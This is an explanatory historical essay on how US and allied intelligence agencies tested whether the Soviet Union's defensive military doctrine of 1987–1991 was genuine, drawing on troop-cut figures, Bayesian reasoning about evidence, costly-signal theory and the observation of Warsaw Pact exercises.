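# How Western Intelligence Judged Whether Soviet Defensive Doctrine Was Genuine, 1987–1991

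## What did the Soviet Union promise, and who in the West judged it?

Between 1987 and 1991 the Soviet Union announced that its military doctrine had become defensive, and then began to cut and rebuild its forces in Europe. In May 1987 it and its six allies in the Warsaw Pact, the alliance Moscow had led since 1955, declared their doctrine "strictly defensive". On 7 December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since March 1985, told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for NATO, the Western alliance, to reciprocate.

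Intelligence analysts in the United States and the other NATO countries had to decide whether the Soviet Union's new defensive doctrine was a real change, a way to buy time while the Soviet economy recovered, or deception. NATO could safely shrink its own armies if the change was real, but otherwise it would be making the mistake that a hostile Moscow would have hoped for. According to the CIA historian Fischer (1999), in *US Intelligence on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, 1989-1991*, Brent Scowcroft, who became President George Bush's national security adviser in January 1989, worried that the United States might disarm while the Soviet military structure stayed intact.

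### What Soviet forces in Europe were for

The Warsaw Pact was nominally a defensive alliance, but its war plans were offensive. *The Fate of the Soviet Bloc's Military Alliance* (Kramer, 2025), a history based largely on archives opened since the Cold War, describes a strategy of blitzkrieg-style assault on Western Europe by Soviet and East European troops, with extensive Soviet nuclear strikes. Except for Romania's, the allied armies trained mostly to attack and spent little time on defending their own countries. Kramer sees a second purpose in this, since an ally with no defenses facing east could not easily resist a Soviet intervention like the one that crushed the Czechoslovak reform movement in 1968.

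The Soviet army kept its strongest forces in the forward area (East Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary). The US Army analyst Kipp (1990) explains in *Western Threat Perception and the Military Doctrine of the Warsaw Treaty Organization* that these forces were heavy in tanks and, in a war, were to carry the fighting into enemy territory at once. Their first targets would be NATO's nuclear weapons and its means of commanding troops. Lecturers at the Soviet General Staff's academy taught in the mid-1970s that such a campaign should open with massed surprise air strikes on airfields, beginning with those that held nuclear-armed aircraft.

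Speed mattered because NATO relied on the threat of using nuclear weapons if it was losing a conventional war. A fast enough Soviet advance might destroy many of those weapons, or overrun the defense before NATO governments had agreed to fire them. Kipp thought that surprise would slow NATO's response on the ground while hurrying its decision about nuclear weapons. So Western governments feared a short-notice attack more than the size of the Soviet army, and they would judge any Soviet promise with that attack in mind.

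### Doctrine in the Soviet sense

The word "doctrine" caused trouble from the start because the two sides defined it differently. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff used it for the fundamental principles that guide military forces' actions, roughly what an officer learns from a field manual. Soviet writers used it much more broadly, for the state's official views on what a future war would be like, how the country should prepare for it and how its forces should fight it.

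This body of views had two parts. The Communist Party set the sociopolitical part, which covered who threatened the country, how likely war was, what kind of war it would be, on what terms it might end and how heavy a burden society should carry to prepare for it. The General Staff, the central planning body of the Soviet armed forces, drafted most of the military-technical part, which covered the forces' organization, equipment, training and methods of fighting. Under Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country until 1982, the officers had come to dominate doctrine as a whole. Gorbachev reasserted the party's authority over it.

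In July 1987 the new defense minister, Dmitrii Yazov, defined doctrine as a system of basic views that began with the prevention of war. Older definitions had begun with the nature of a possible war and the means of conducting it. This was new for the sociopolitical part of doctrine, and Kipp treats it as a serious change. However, it settled very little about the military-technical part, and Western analysts had good reasons to consider the two parts separately.

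One reason for Western doubt was historical. Soviet leaders had always said that they would fight only a just war in defense of socialism, and Soviet planners had always interpreted that idea to allow invasions. V. K. Triandafillov, a theorist of deep offensives, estimated in 1929 that successful operations could take ground 200 to 250 kilometers deep in three or four weeks, and that in small states the army's political staff would then have two or three weeks to install Soviet rule. From the 1950s on, Soviet leaders also declared that war was not inevitable, that nobody could win a nuclear war and that they would not use nuclear weapons first. Meanwhile, they kept a large force in Eastern Europe that was built and trained to attack.

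Even a Western analyst who accepted every word of the sociopolitical part could not tell from it whether the war plans had changed, because a government can sincerely intend never to start a war and still plan to win one by attacking as soon as the other side starts it. An army that trains to drive into West Germany on the first day of a war looks much the same whichever side is supposed to have fired first, and its own leaders would decide whether the other side had started the war.

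### The Berlin declaration of May 1987

The Warsaw Pact's leaders met in Berlin on 28 and 29 May 1987 and signed a document on their common military doctrine. East Germany's UN ambassador circulated the English text (Ott, 1987, *Letter dated 29 May 1987 from the Permanent Representative*). The seven leaders promised never to start military action unless they were themselves attacked, never to use nuclear weapons first, and to keep their forces to the "limits sufficient for defense". They also said that they had no territorial demands and regarded no state or people as their enemy.

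Most of this belongs to the sociopolitical part of doctrine, and the leaders did not present it as a change. In their communiqué, they "reiterate" that their doctrine is defensive and say that any attacker would still meet a "crushing blow", which leaves considerable room for a counteroffensive. They also called the existing military parity between East and West a decisive factor in preventing war, and announced no unilateral cuts.

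The leaders went further in one of the document's aims, which was to reduce forces in Europe until neither side could "stage a surprise attack against the other side or offensive operations in general". An outsider could in principle check this, because it concerned what armies would be able to do. But it was an aim for negotiation, and both alliances would have to agree to it. The leaders admitted that each side had more of some weapons, and proposed that whichever side was ahead should make the larger cut. They also invited NATO to send experts, including military men, to Warsaw or Brussels before the end of 1987 to compare the two alliances' doctrines.

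According to Kramer, the idea for the document came, unusually, from civilian advisers whom Gorbachev had brought in from the foreign ministry, the party apparatus and the research institutes. They wrote a draft, the General Staff modified it, and the other Pact governments received it in early May. The final text differed little from the Soviet draft. Senior Soviet officers accepted it grudgingly. Marshal Viktor Kulikov, the Pact's commander, continued to insist, publicly and privately, that its forces must be able to destroy an opponent through "resolute offensive operations".

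In *Eastern Europe's northern tier and proposed changes in Warsaw Pact military doctrine*, a paper for the RAND research institute, Stoecker (1988) suggested that officers in Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany might lack enthusiasm for the new doctrine because it affected the defense of their homelands and their influence within the alliance. Their governments, by contrast, were issuing disarmament proposals of their own.

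Soviet writers summed up the new policy as "reasonable sufficiency" or "defensive sufficiency", meaning a force large enough to repel an attack but too small to launch an offensive. Neither formula specified the size of that force, which depended on the attack one expected. The General Staff habitually planned for the worst case, so its officers might have judged almost the whole existing army to be no more than sufficient. American intelligence agencies interpreted the formulas as part of an argument inside the Soviet leadership about how much was enough for defense, in which Gorbachev wanted money for the civilian economy.

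### What Gorbachev promised on 7 December 1988

Until late 1988, Soviet proposals to cut armies in Europe depended on reciprocal cuts. In his 1988 speech to the United Nations, Gorbachev dropped that condition and gave figures. The two English versions of the speech in use make the same promises but describe the remaining divisions differently. In the Soviet Mission's text, printed in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Address* (1988), they would become "clearly defensive"; in the translation in Gorbachev (1988), *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)*, they would become "unambiguously defensive".

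| What he promised | Amount | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the armed forces | 500,000 troops | All Soviet forces |
| Tank divisions to withdraw and disband | 6 | East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary |
| Troops to remove | 50,000 | East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary |
| Tanks to remove | 5,000 (later 5,300) | East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary |
| Assault landing and assault crossing units to withdraw | No figure | East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary |
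| Total cut in tanks | 10,000 | Atlantic-to-the-Urals zone, Soviet forces |
| Total cut in artillery | 8,500 systems | Atlantic-to-the-Urals zone, Soviet forces |
| Total cut in combat aircraft | 800 | Atlantic-to-the-Urals zone, Soviet forces |
| Divisions to reorganize, with far fewer tanks | All that remained | Territory of the Warsaw Pact allies |

The Atlantic-to-the-Urals zone covers Europe, including the western Soviet Union, so the 10,000 tanks include the 5,000 from the forward area. Some later accounts miss this, including one by the National Security Archive (2008), a research institute in Washington, which counts all 10,000 as withdrawals from Eastern Europe. Gorbachev promised to complete the cuts within two years, which American agencies took to mean by January 1991. He also promised significant reductions in Soviet Asia and the return of most Soviet troops from Mongolia, but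 gave no figures.

Fischer puts Soviet strength at the time at about 5.2 million men, 53,000 tanks, 29,000 artillery systems and 4,880 combat aircraft. Gorbachev was offering to cut about a tenth of the men, a fifth of the tanks, three tenths of the artillery and a sixth of the aircraft. This was a large offer to make unasked, but it would not have brought the two alliances level. A week after the speech, the British minister William Waldegrave called the cuts an important and welcome first step in a written answer printed in Hansard, the parliamentary record (*HC Deb 14 December 1988 vol 143 c570W*, 1988). He added that they would leave the Warsaw Pact with about 2.5 times NATO's tanks and artillery, down from roughly three times.

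Since the Pact would keep its lead in numbers, it mattered greatly which units left. Assault crossing units get troops across rivers under fire, and assault landing (air assault) troops land by helicopter behind enemy lines. An army needs both to advance quickly across West Germany, but can do without most of them if it only means to hold its ground. The promise to reorganize divisions for defense was the least precise. Gorbachev did not define a defensive division, and the only measure he gave was the loss of many tanks. Western analysts had to work out for themselves how to tell whether a division had become defensive, and whether the promised units had really left.

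### The judges

In the United States, several agencies did this work, and they did not always agree. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA)'s Office of Soviet Analysis studied the Soviet economy, leadership and army. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) served the Defense Department, whose commanders would have had to fight Soviet forces in a war. The State Department had a small Bureau of Intelligence and Research. The National Security Agency intercepted communications, and the Army, Navy and Air Force each had an intelligence chief.

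Each agency could write its own papers, but the agencies made their most formal judgments together in a National Intelligence Estimate. The Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA and oversaw the other agencies, issued it in his own name. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior specialists under him, did much of the work. Its national intelligence officer for the region arranged a draft, and representatives of the agencies argued over the wording until most could accept it. The heads of the agencies then met as the National Foreign Intelligence Board to approve the text. The council also issued shorter memoranda, which were quicker to produce and suited to reporting how many tanks had left by a given month.

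An agency head who disagreed with an estimate could not block it, but he could have his dissent printed in it under his official title. The CIA's *Trends and Developments in Warsaw Pact Theater Forces and Doctrine* (1989), the first estimate on these forces after Gorbachev's speech, includes one such dissent. A footnote to its opening paragraph refers readers to an "alternative key judgment", in which the director of the DIA thought further large cuts in military spending less likely than the majority did. Because of the footnote's placement, even an official who read only the first page would learn of the disagreement.

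The procedure made it hard to get a forecast far from the common view into writing. On the day of the UN speech, Douglas MacEachin, head of the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis, was testifying to the Senate intelligence committee in closed session. He expected Gorbachev to shift resources away from the military, but he dismissed the rumor of very large troop cuts as plausible but unfounded. During the hearing, news arrived that Gorbachev had announced a cut of 500,000 troops. MacEachin told the senators that if his office had forecast such a cut a week earlier, "we would have been told we were crazy", and that it had struggled to have even a forecast of 50,000 to 60,000 taken seriously. The National Security Archive has published the transcript.

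The allies made their own judgments. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee drew up agreed assessments for ministers. West Germany, where most of the fighting would have taken place, had a foreign intelligence service that watched the East German garrisons from close by. Britain, France and the United States also kept small military missions in East Germany. Under agreements dating from the 1940s, their officers could drive around the country and observe Soviet units directly. NATO's own staff depended largely on what member governments chose to share.

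### Timeline

- **29 May 1987:** The Warsaw Pact's leaders sign the Berlin declaration on military doctrine. The next day the Soviet defense minister, Sergei Sokolov, resigns after a young West German lands a light aircraft beside Red Square, and Yazov takes over.
- **December 1987:** Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan sign the treaty abolishing American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range.
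- **November 1988:** A special US estimate on Soviet arms control policy forecasts that Moscow will prefer negotiated, mutual cuts in Europe.
- **7 December 1988:** Gorbachev announces the unilateral cuts at the United Nations.
- **February 1989:** Kulikov loses his command of the Pact's forces. The US estimate of Warsaw Pact forces and doctrine through the 1990s carries this month on its cover, but the agencies used information up to 7 March and so finished it later.
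- **March 1989:** The Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE) talks open in Vienna.
- **September to November 1989:** US agencies revise their estimate of how much warning NATO would have of a war, and the National Intelligence Council reports on the progress of the withdrawals. The Berlin Wall opens on 9 November.
- **September 1990:** East Germany leaves the Warsaw Pact, days before German unification on 3 October.
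- **19 November 1990:** The members of both alliances sign the CFE treaty in Paris.
- **January 1991:** The deadline for the cuts that Gorbachev promised in 1988 falls due.
- **1 July 1991:** The remaining members disband the Warsaw Pact.

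## What evidence could tell a real change from a pretended one?

A Western analyst who asked whether the new doctrine was genuine was really asking four things, and evidence that settled one of them could be worthless for the rest:

- Had the war plans changed, or did the General Staff still mean to answer any war by driving into West Germany?
- Had the ability to attack fallen, whatever the plans were?
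- Was the motive benign, or did Soviet leaders still hope to gain at the West's expense?
- Would the change last if the economy recovered or Gorbachev fell?

A weaker Soviet ability to attack did not necessarily mean that Soviet intentions had changed or that the change would last. A government that has run out of money may scrap thousands of tanks without becoming any less hostile to its neighbors. A sincere leader may be replaced by one who inherits offensive plans that the generals never rewrote. The ability to attack mattered most for defending West Germany over the following year, but a NATO government about to disband units that would take years to rebuild had more reason to care whether the change would last.

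US agencies treated Soviet leaders' motives and the permanence of the changes as separate questions. In the National Intelligence Council's April 1989 estimate of Soviet intentions, *Soviet Policy Toward the West*, which Fischer reprints in full, most analysts expected that the process Gorbachev had started would, if it continued, permanently change Soviet conduct "whether or not that is the current leadership's intention".

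### Five explanations for the same cuts

The US agencies thought economic need explained most of what Gorbachev was doing. In the CIA's February 1989 estimate, they concluded that he was cutting the army mainly to move money and factories into the civilian economy, and that he had acted in 1988 partly because the deadlines for the 1991–95 economic plan were close. He had promised to cut defense spending by 14.2 percent and arms procurement by 19.5 percent within two years. In April the agencies estimated that the troop cuts, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the scrapping of missiles under the 1987 treaty would together save only about 6 percent of defense spending, so he would have to cut more to keep his promise.

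Another possibility was that the army was adapting to NATO's new weapons, some of which could strike far behind the front. Soviet troops had been training more for defense since the late 1970s. Even before Gorbachev's cuts, the army had begun moving toward formations that combined tanks with infantry and other arms. Newer weapons were also more capable and more expensive, so the agencies expected the Soviets to buy fewer of them than they retired. The army might have cut tanks for these reasons anyway.

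The agencies also believed that Gorbachev wanted to weaken Western European support for defense spending and, above all, to stop NATO from modernizing its short-range nuclear weapons. They expected him to announce cuts in Soviet short-range weapons as NATO approached its decision on the Lance missile.

Analysts disagreed over the remaining two explanations. Some thought Moscow wanted a breathing space and might return to its old conduct once the economy recovered, which they thought could take until the next century. Others believed Soviet leaders had really rethought their interests and ideology.

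These explanations could all be partly true. In April the agencies wrote that the new policy grew largely out of weakness and also had an "offensive intent". But each explanation implied that something different should happen next.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic need | Spending, arms output and troop numbers fall together; factories turn to civilian goods | Arms spending that keeps rising for years |
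| Adaptation to NATO's new weapons | Fewer tanks per division, more infantry and air defense, more defensive training, well-funded research | Modern equipment withdrawn with nothing to replace it |
| Campaign to slow NATO modernization | Well-publicized cuts timed to Western decisions, with little change out of sight | Expensive cuts that continue after NATO has decided |
| Breathing space before a new buildup | Real cuts for a decade or so; arms plants and research teams kept intact | Surrender of things that are hard to regain, such as control of Eastern Europe |
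| Real conversion | New war plans and training, published budgets, civilian control of the army | Continued secrecy and continued practice of the old offensive |

Much of the evidence on the left side of this table fits more than one explanation. Both tank cuts and speeches about defense fit all five. The same problem appears in the April estimate, where the agencies agreed about the outlook for the next five to seven years and disagreed only about what would come afterwards. Analysts who expected a breathing space and those who expected a lasting change were therefore forecasting nearly the same events until the mid-1990s. If both were right about those years, no events in that period could have settled the argument.

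### How much a sign is worth

Evidence supports an explanation to the extent that it is more likely if the explanation is true than if it is false, so evidence that is merely consistent with an explanation may not support it.

In an invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the Soviet change is real. She then sees a sign that she would expect 90 percent of the time if the change is real and 80 percent of the time if it is not. A speech praising defensive doctrine might be such a sign, since a deceiver would make it too. In 100 cases like hers, the change is real in 30, and the sign appears in 27 of those. It is not real in the other 70, and the sign appears in 56 of those. The change is therefore real in 27 of the 83 cases where the sign appears, so her estimate should rise from 30 percent to about 33 percent.

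Now suppose the sign is 60 percent likely if the change is real and 10 percent likely if it is not. It appears in 18 of the 30 real cases and 7 of the 70 others. Since the change is real in 18 of those 25 cases, her belief should rise to 72 percent. This sign is less common than the speech, even when the change is real, but a pretender rarely produces it.

The method is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence. Ten signs, each 90 percent likely from an honest reformer and 80 percent likely from a pretender, would together raise the analyst's belief only to about 58 percent, and only if they were independent. Ten speeches by officials following one party line are closer to a single sign. A missing sign can matter more. If the analyst looked for the speech and Moscow never made it, her belief should fall to about 18 percent, because an honest reformer would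 very probably have spoken.

The analyst's starting estimate matters too. An analyst who began by giving a real change a 5 percent chance and then saw the strong sign should only reach 24 percent, so two careful people could see the same withdrawal and still disagree. They could also disagree about how likely a hostile Soviet Union would be to make the withdrawal, and more evidence of the same sort would not settle that disagreement.

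Analysts knew from earlier cases that a Soviet leader could make deep troop cuts or friendly agreements without a lasting change of aims. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union until 1964, cut its ground forces by more than 2 million men and still challenged the United States over West Berlin and Cuba. Brezhnev used détente, the relaxation of tension with the West in the 1970s, to act more boldly in the Third World. The agencies thought Gorbachev's case was different because the Soviet economy under Khrushchev had been growing at the fastest rate in its history, which gave him little reason to change the system. This argument is reasonable, but it rests on a comparison with only two earlier leaders.

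The evidence against a real change was often just as weak. Soviet factories built more tanks in 1988 than in any other year since the Second World War, and the agencies' preliminary figures showed arms procurement growing by 3 to 4 percent a year under Gorbachev. Continued tank production was consistent with deception, but also with a real reform in which factories were still filling orders that Gorbachev had not yet cancelled.

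### Signals that a hostile state could not afford

Scholars of international relations use the term "costly signal" for an action that would harm a hostile state's plans too much for it to fake. Kydd (2000) built a formal model of how one state can reassure another with such signals and applied it to Gorbachev. His main result is that reassurance can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The other side can then judge a state's intentions by whether it makes concessions that could be exploited, because an untrustworthy state would not run the same risk.

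A cruder version, again with invented numbers, leaves out that risk and shows only why the loss from giving up attack forces must be greater for a hostile state than for a peaceful one. Suppose a hostile state values its attack forces at 10, because it may want to use them, while a peaceful state values the same forces at 3, because they help somewhat in defense. Either would gain 5 if the West relaxed. Giving up the forces would leave the peaceful state with a net gain of 2 and the hostile state with a net loss of 5, so only the peaceful state would do it.

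If the cuts also save money worth 6 to either state, the peaceful state comes out 8 ahead and the hostile state 1 ahead, so both would make them. The cuts then no longer show which kind of state is making them, even though they remove just as many forces.

Gorbachev's announced cut of 500,000 troops would save money that the Soviet economy badly needed, so its size was weaker evidence of his motive than it seemed. The choice of which forces to cut could be better evidence. A government that only wanted to save money could have found the same savings elsewhere, so if Moscow gave up the bridging units and forward tanks that a short-notice attack needed most, saving money would not by itself explain the choice.

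Critics have attacked the theory from two sides. According to Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, offensive realists hold that states must assume the worst about each other, so even two peaceful rivals end up competing. Their opponents reply that a peaceful state should be able to find a signal costly enough to be believed but not too dangerous to send. On the offensive realists' view, NATO should have ignored Gorbachev's motive and watched only the Soviet ability to attack. That is a safe way to judge existing forces, but it doesn't help a government decide how far to trust a rival's future conduct, and NATO had to make some guess about that before it cut its own forces.

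*Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on nine cases of Soviet reassurance, argues that American policymakers believed a signal when the Soviet leaders who sent it had put themselves in political danger at home, and otherwise did not. This fits Gorbachev fairly well, since the agencies noted in April 1989 that he had forced through changes "even at some risk to his political position". But the danger that made his sincerity easier to believe also made him more likely to lose power, and the analysts who doubted that the change would last gave his political weakness as one of their reasons.

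### What intelligence services look at

A signal works only if somebody notices it, and *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Yarhi-Milo, tests whether governments do. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study three cases: American views of the Soviet Union under President Jimmy Carter, American views of it in Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany. For each case she asked whether observers based their conclusions on the rival's military strength, its costly actions, or whatever their own beliefs and jobs led them to notice.

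The theory of costly signals only partly explains how American leaders judged Gorbachev, though his actions should have made these years an easy case for it. By 1988 he had accepted a treaty that required him to destroy more missiles than the Americans did, had begun to leave Afghanistan, and had proposed competitive elections with secret ballots. Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, changed their minds about Soviet intentions in the spring of 1988, citing the withdrawal and the reforms. But Reagan also relied heavily on his personal impression of Gorbachev from their four summit meetings, and making that impression required no sacrifice from Gorbachev. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary until 1987, wrote in 1990 that neither the treaty nor Afghanistan showed that Moscow had given up its aggressive aims.

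The intelligence agencies behaved differently from all three men. Yarhi-Milo found that their estimates from 1985 to 1988 judged Soviet aims mainly by military capabilities and hardly responded to Gorbachev's costly actions. She thinks the reason is partly organizational. Intelligence services spend most of their effort counting weapons, which they can track for years, so they also use those counts to judge intentions. In the 1980s the agencies overestimated Soviet strategic forces and defense spending, and she argues that this made them overstate Soviet hostility.

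Her evidence supports her description of the agencies' conduct better than her explanation for it. She concedes that their conduct fits equally well with the simpler idea that a rival's arsenal is a reasonable guide to its aims, and the Soviet arsenal was still growing in those years. She does not try to establish whether the agencies were right. All three cases concern Western democracies, because she could not get comparable records from other governments.

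She also seems to have misdated the estimate of Warsaw Pact forces and doctrine. She places it a few days after the Berlin Wall fell and cites it as proof that the agencies still saw hostile intentions then. The agencies wrote it in early 1989, months before the Wall fell, and described the coming changes as the most significant in Soviet conventional forces since Khrushchev's cuts.

By April the agencies had moved further from the habit she describes. They forecast that Soviet defense spending would fall, although their own figures showed procurement rising, and they based the forecast on recent decisions in Moscow and on what officials were saying in public and in private. This forecast came after the period she studied, so it does not refute her finding, but it shows that the habit could change within months.

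She also found that whether a rival's forces were offensive or defensive in type had little effect on what decision makers concluded about its aims. So even if Gorbachev fully kept his promise of "clearly defensive" divisions, presidents and ministers might not notice the change.

### The list of April 1989

In the April estimate, the National Intelligence Council listed three things the agencies would watch over the next two to three years: Soviet acceptance of real liberalization in Eastern Europe, completion of the announced cuts, and substantial conversion of the defense industry to civilian production.

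Liberalization in Eastern Europe was the hardest of these signs to fake. Moscow had used force in 1968 to keep its hold on the region, and the agencies expected that if a Communist party lost its dominance, the case in Moscow for a crackdown would grow stronger. A Soviet leader who wanted only a breathing space had strong reason to order one, because an economic recovery would not easily restore Soviet control once the party had fallen. Restraint could still come from weakness rather than goodwill, but the result for NATO's planners would be much the same.

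Completing the cuts would at least partly answer the question of Soviet military ability and would rule out a plain lie. But it would do little to show why the Soviets made the cuts, since a poor government, a modernizing army and a patient enemy would all have reasons to complete them.

Analysts could learn something about Soviet economic need from the conversion of the defense industry, but rather little about what would happen afterwards. The agencies expected cuts to fall especially on tank and aircraft production, because those resources were easy to turn to civilian needs. The same resources might also have been easy to return to military production.

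The agencies knew that three signs over two or three years could not show that a change would last. For the longer term they looked less at particular policies than at whether the Soviet Union became a more open society. The fuller list in Fischer's reprint includes legislative oversight of defense, the release of significant data on the defense budget, open debate about military policy, limits on the security police and freer travel. These are good tests of whether a change will last, because a government that has to explain its budget to a legislature cannot rearm quietly. But these changes take time, and most had barely begun in April 1989.

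Neither list included war plans. The General Staff kept those secret, and a Soviet leader could liberalize Poland, scrap the tanks and publish the budget without changing them. Western analysts had to infer the plans from the army's exercises.

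## What did Soviet military exercises show?

Soviet troops had to practice in the open, where foreigners could sometimes watch, and Soviet commanders encouraged foreigners to do so. According to an April 1990 memorandum by US agencies, since published by the CIA, senior Soviet officers told their Western counterparts in 1986 and 1987 that doctrine had changed, and that anyone who observed Warsaw Pact exercises and training should be able to see the change. Yazov and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then chief of the General Staff, made the same point to Americans in 1988.

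### What outsiders could watch

Until 1987 Western governments could rely only on the Helsinki accord of 1975, which asked states to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops and let them decide whether to invite observers. The Soviet Union ignored even this accord during the Polish crisis of 1980–81.

In September 1986 thirty-five states signed a stricter agreement in Stockholm. *Constraining Ground Force Exercises of NATO and the Warsaw Pact* (Blackwill and Legro, 1989) summarizes its rules. Robert Blackwill co-wrote the article before joining Bush's National Security Council staff.

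| Size of the exercise | What the host state had to do |
|---|---|
| 13,000 troops (3,000 if airborne or amphibious) or 300 tanks | List it in a yearly exchange of data, due by 15 November, and give notice 42 days ahead |
| 17,000 troops (5,000 if airborne or amphibious) | Admit two observers from each of the other states |
| 40,000 troops | Give preliminary data for the second year ahead |
| 75,000 troops | Give notice at least 13 months ahead |

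A state that still had doubts could demand an inspection, but no state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one a year from the same country. States did not have to give advance notice of alerts that took the troops involved by surprise.

Much Soviet training fell below these thresholds. A Soviet division had between 11,500 and 12,500 men, so, as Blackwill and Legro point out, it could exercise alone without giving notice. The exceptions were the tank divisions in Eastern Europe, which had at least 319 tanks each and would have crossed the 300-tank threshold if they had used them all. But the reorganization that followed Gorbachev's speech was to leave each of them with about 250 tanks, which would make them less threatening but also allow them to exercise alone without notice.

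The rules also did not cover most of the exercises in which commanders practiced running a war. According to the CIA's *Warsaw Pact Exercises*, a paper containing information from 1981, each Soviet military district and each group of forces abroad was supposed to hold one staff exercise a year for a front (a wartime formation of several armies) and two to four for a single army. Headquarters and signals units went into the field, but the organizers could bring as few other troops as they liked, so a staff could rehearse an advance across West Germany without moving a tank. The paper's unnamed author evidently knew Polish military planning from the inside, but the CIA circulated the paper as raw information, without a final evaluation.

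Western governments also gathered information without invitations. Their military missions followed units around East Germany, their attachés traveled from the embassies, and their intelligence services recruited agents and listened to radio traffic and radar. The Pact used deception to counter this. From the early 1970s, Polish signals units imitated the headquarters taking part in each big summer exercise. They operated from a different part of the country and moved in directions meant to mislead NATO. Double agents sold false documents mixed with true information that the Pact knew NATO already had. Other disinformation drew foreign diplomats toward places where little was happening.

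### The old pattern

Before Gorbachev, nearly all Pact exercises followed the same pattern. The enemy attacked first and gained some ground. Pact troops contained the attack, regrouped and received reinforcements. Then they launched counteroffensives that destroyed the attacker, recovered the lost territory and sometimes advanced deep into enemy territory. The troops practiced fast, long-range tank attacks with air support, and quick river crossings with help from paratroops and helicopter-borne infantry.

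NATO's exercises began in much the same way, but its troops normally stopped once they had retaken the ground they had lost. Both alliances always cast the other as the aggressor, so analysts could learn little from who struck first and far more from how deep the counterattack went.

The CIA's informant reported that in exercises for the Polish front, one part of the force attacked through northern West Germany toward Brussels, and another went up the Jutland peninsula to Skagen, at the northern tip of Denmark. Three Polish divisions landed by sea and air on Zealand, the island where Copenhagen stands.

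He also explained that such exercises resembled the real war plans without copying them. Nobody could base a front-level or army-level exercise on the actual plan, and officers considered doing so treason. But a scenario that contradicted the plan's basic assumptions would not have won approval. So the organizers changed the unit numbers, mobilization times and axis of attack. The Polish front practiced advancing in three directions, only one of which nearly matched its wartime task. When it exercised in that direction, its boundaries with neighboring fronts were within 30 to 50 kilometers of the real ones, and it entered battle within 24 hours of the planned time. The overall balance of forces usually stayed within 5 to 7 percent of reality.

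The opening, defensive phase was one of the least realistic parts of the exercises. Because every scenario began with a surprise NATO attack, Pact armies started their offensive from inside Pact territory, farther from the West German border than in the real plans. The difference was 30 to 40 kilometers in exercises that Soviet officers ran and up to 120 kilometers in Polish ones. The Soviets were always reluctant to approve exercises with such deep NATO advances. A Western analyst who took the defensive phase as a sign of peaceful planning would have been badly misled.

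This account comes from one person, who knew Polish planning much better than Soviet planning and whose knowledge ended in 1981. But the US agencies reached a similar conclusion about the years up to 1985. They believed that Soviet forces were structured for fast non-nuclear offensives lasting weeks or perhaps months, and that the pattern of exercises "tended to confirm" that Soviet planners had such a war in mind.

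### What changed from 1987

The Pact announced 28 exercises under the Helsinki rules between 1975 and 1986, then 36 in 1987 and 1988, when NATO announced 30. Most of the increase probably came from the lower notification threshold, which covered exercises that the Pact had previously held without notice. Every East European ally except Romania began to announce a national exercise, which only Hungary had done before. Some US officials claimed to have evidence that the Pact was also grouping unrelated activities to make them large enough to announce, presumably to appear open.

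Exercises also seem to have become smaller, though the Pact had never held many large ones. Since 1980 it had held only five with more than 50,000 troops, while NATO held one or two a year in West Germany. From 1987 most of the national exercises the Soviet army announced involved 13,000 to 25,000 troops. In February 1989 General Mikhail Moiseyev, the new chief of the General Staff, said that the defensive doctrine had reduced the number of major exercises and that smaller units would spend more time training. In July Moscow announced that, because of the force cuts, it would limit some of that autumn's exercises in Eastern Europe to 13,000 troops or fewer. This may well have been restraint, but it also brought those exercises down to the threshold for giving notice and well below the one for admitting observers.

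A Soviet army newspaper reported in December 1987 that units might spend up to half of their training time on defense. When Akhromeyev visited the United States in the summer of 1988, he said that the Soviet army now planned to stay on the defensive for the first three weeks of a war, and that its exercises would reflect this. Neither statement ruled out a later counterattack as deep as the army had always planned.

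The exercises that observers saw did not match these claims very well. In the autumn of 1988 the only defensive action they saw was at one fortified position, which the attackers overran against little resistance. In April 1989 another group found no increase in offensive strength, but doubted that the exercise was really defensive, because the defenders had hidden their tanks poorly and had no anti-aircraft guns. Two months later, however, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, toured the Soviet Union and said afterwards that he had seen exercises and war games that were "truly defensive".

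Blackwill and Legro offered two explanations for the disagreement. The Soviet army might have been changing between visits, since some Pact officers had said the new doctrine would take time to reach the troops. Or the visitors might have had trouble telling whether an exercise was really about attack or defense.

The Pact's planning calendar gives some support to the officers' excuse. According to the CIA's informant, its staffs began work on the next year's exercises each spring, drafted the program over the summer, and had the Pact's commander sign it in October or November. If they still worked this way in the late 1980s, they had settled the 1987 program about six months before the Berlin declaration, and the 1988 exercises were the first they could have planned around it. The 1987 exercises are therefore nearly worthless as a test of the doctrine. The poor showing in autumn 1988 is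 harder to excuse, although one season is a short time to retrain an army. Crowe's favorable report is no stronger as evidence, because he was a guest and his hosts chose what to show him.

### Why defensive training proved little

Even if every observer had come home describing trenches and minefields, analysts would have had good reasons to hesitate.

Defensive training had begun to grow before Gorbachev's policy. Soviet planners had concluded in the 1970s that a war in Europe might stay conventional, at least at first, and that NATO's new anti-tank weapons would make a breakthrough slow. They began to talk of "gnawing" through NATO's defenses, which they had once expected to break through quickly. They also worried that NATO's long-range weapons could cut off their reinforcements. These concerns gave them reason to train troops in defense regardless of who led the country.

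In their February 1989 estimate, the US agencies therefore wrote that the Soviets trained for defense "for a variety of reasons". They mentioned this training mainly as a sign that Moscow expected less warning of an attack. This was sensible, since a hostile Soviet Union would have had the same reasons to train defensively.

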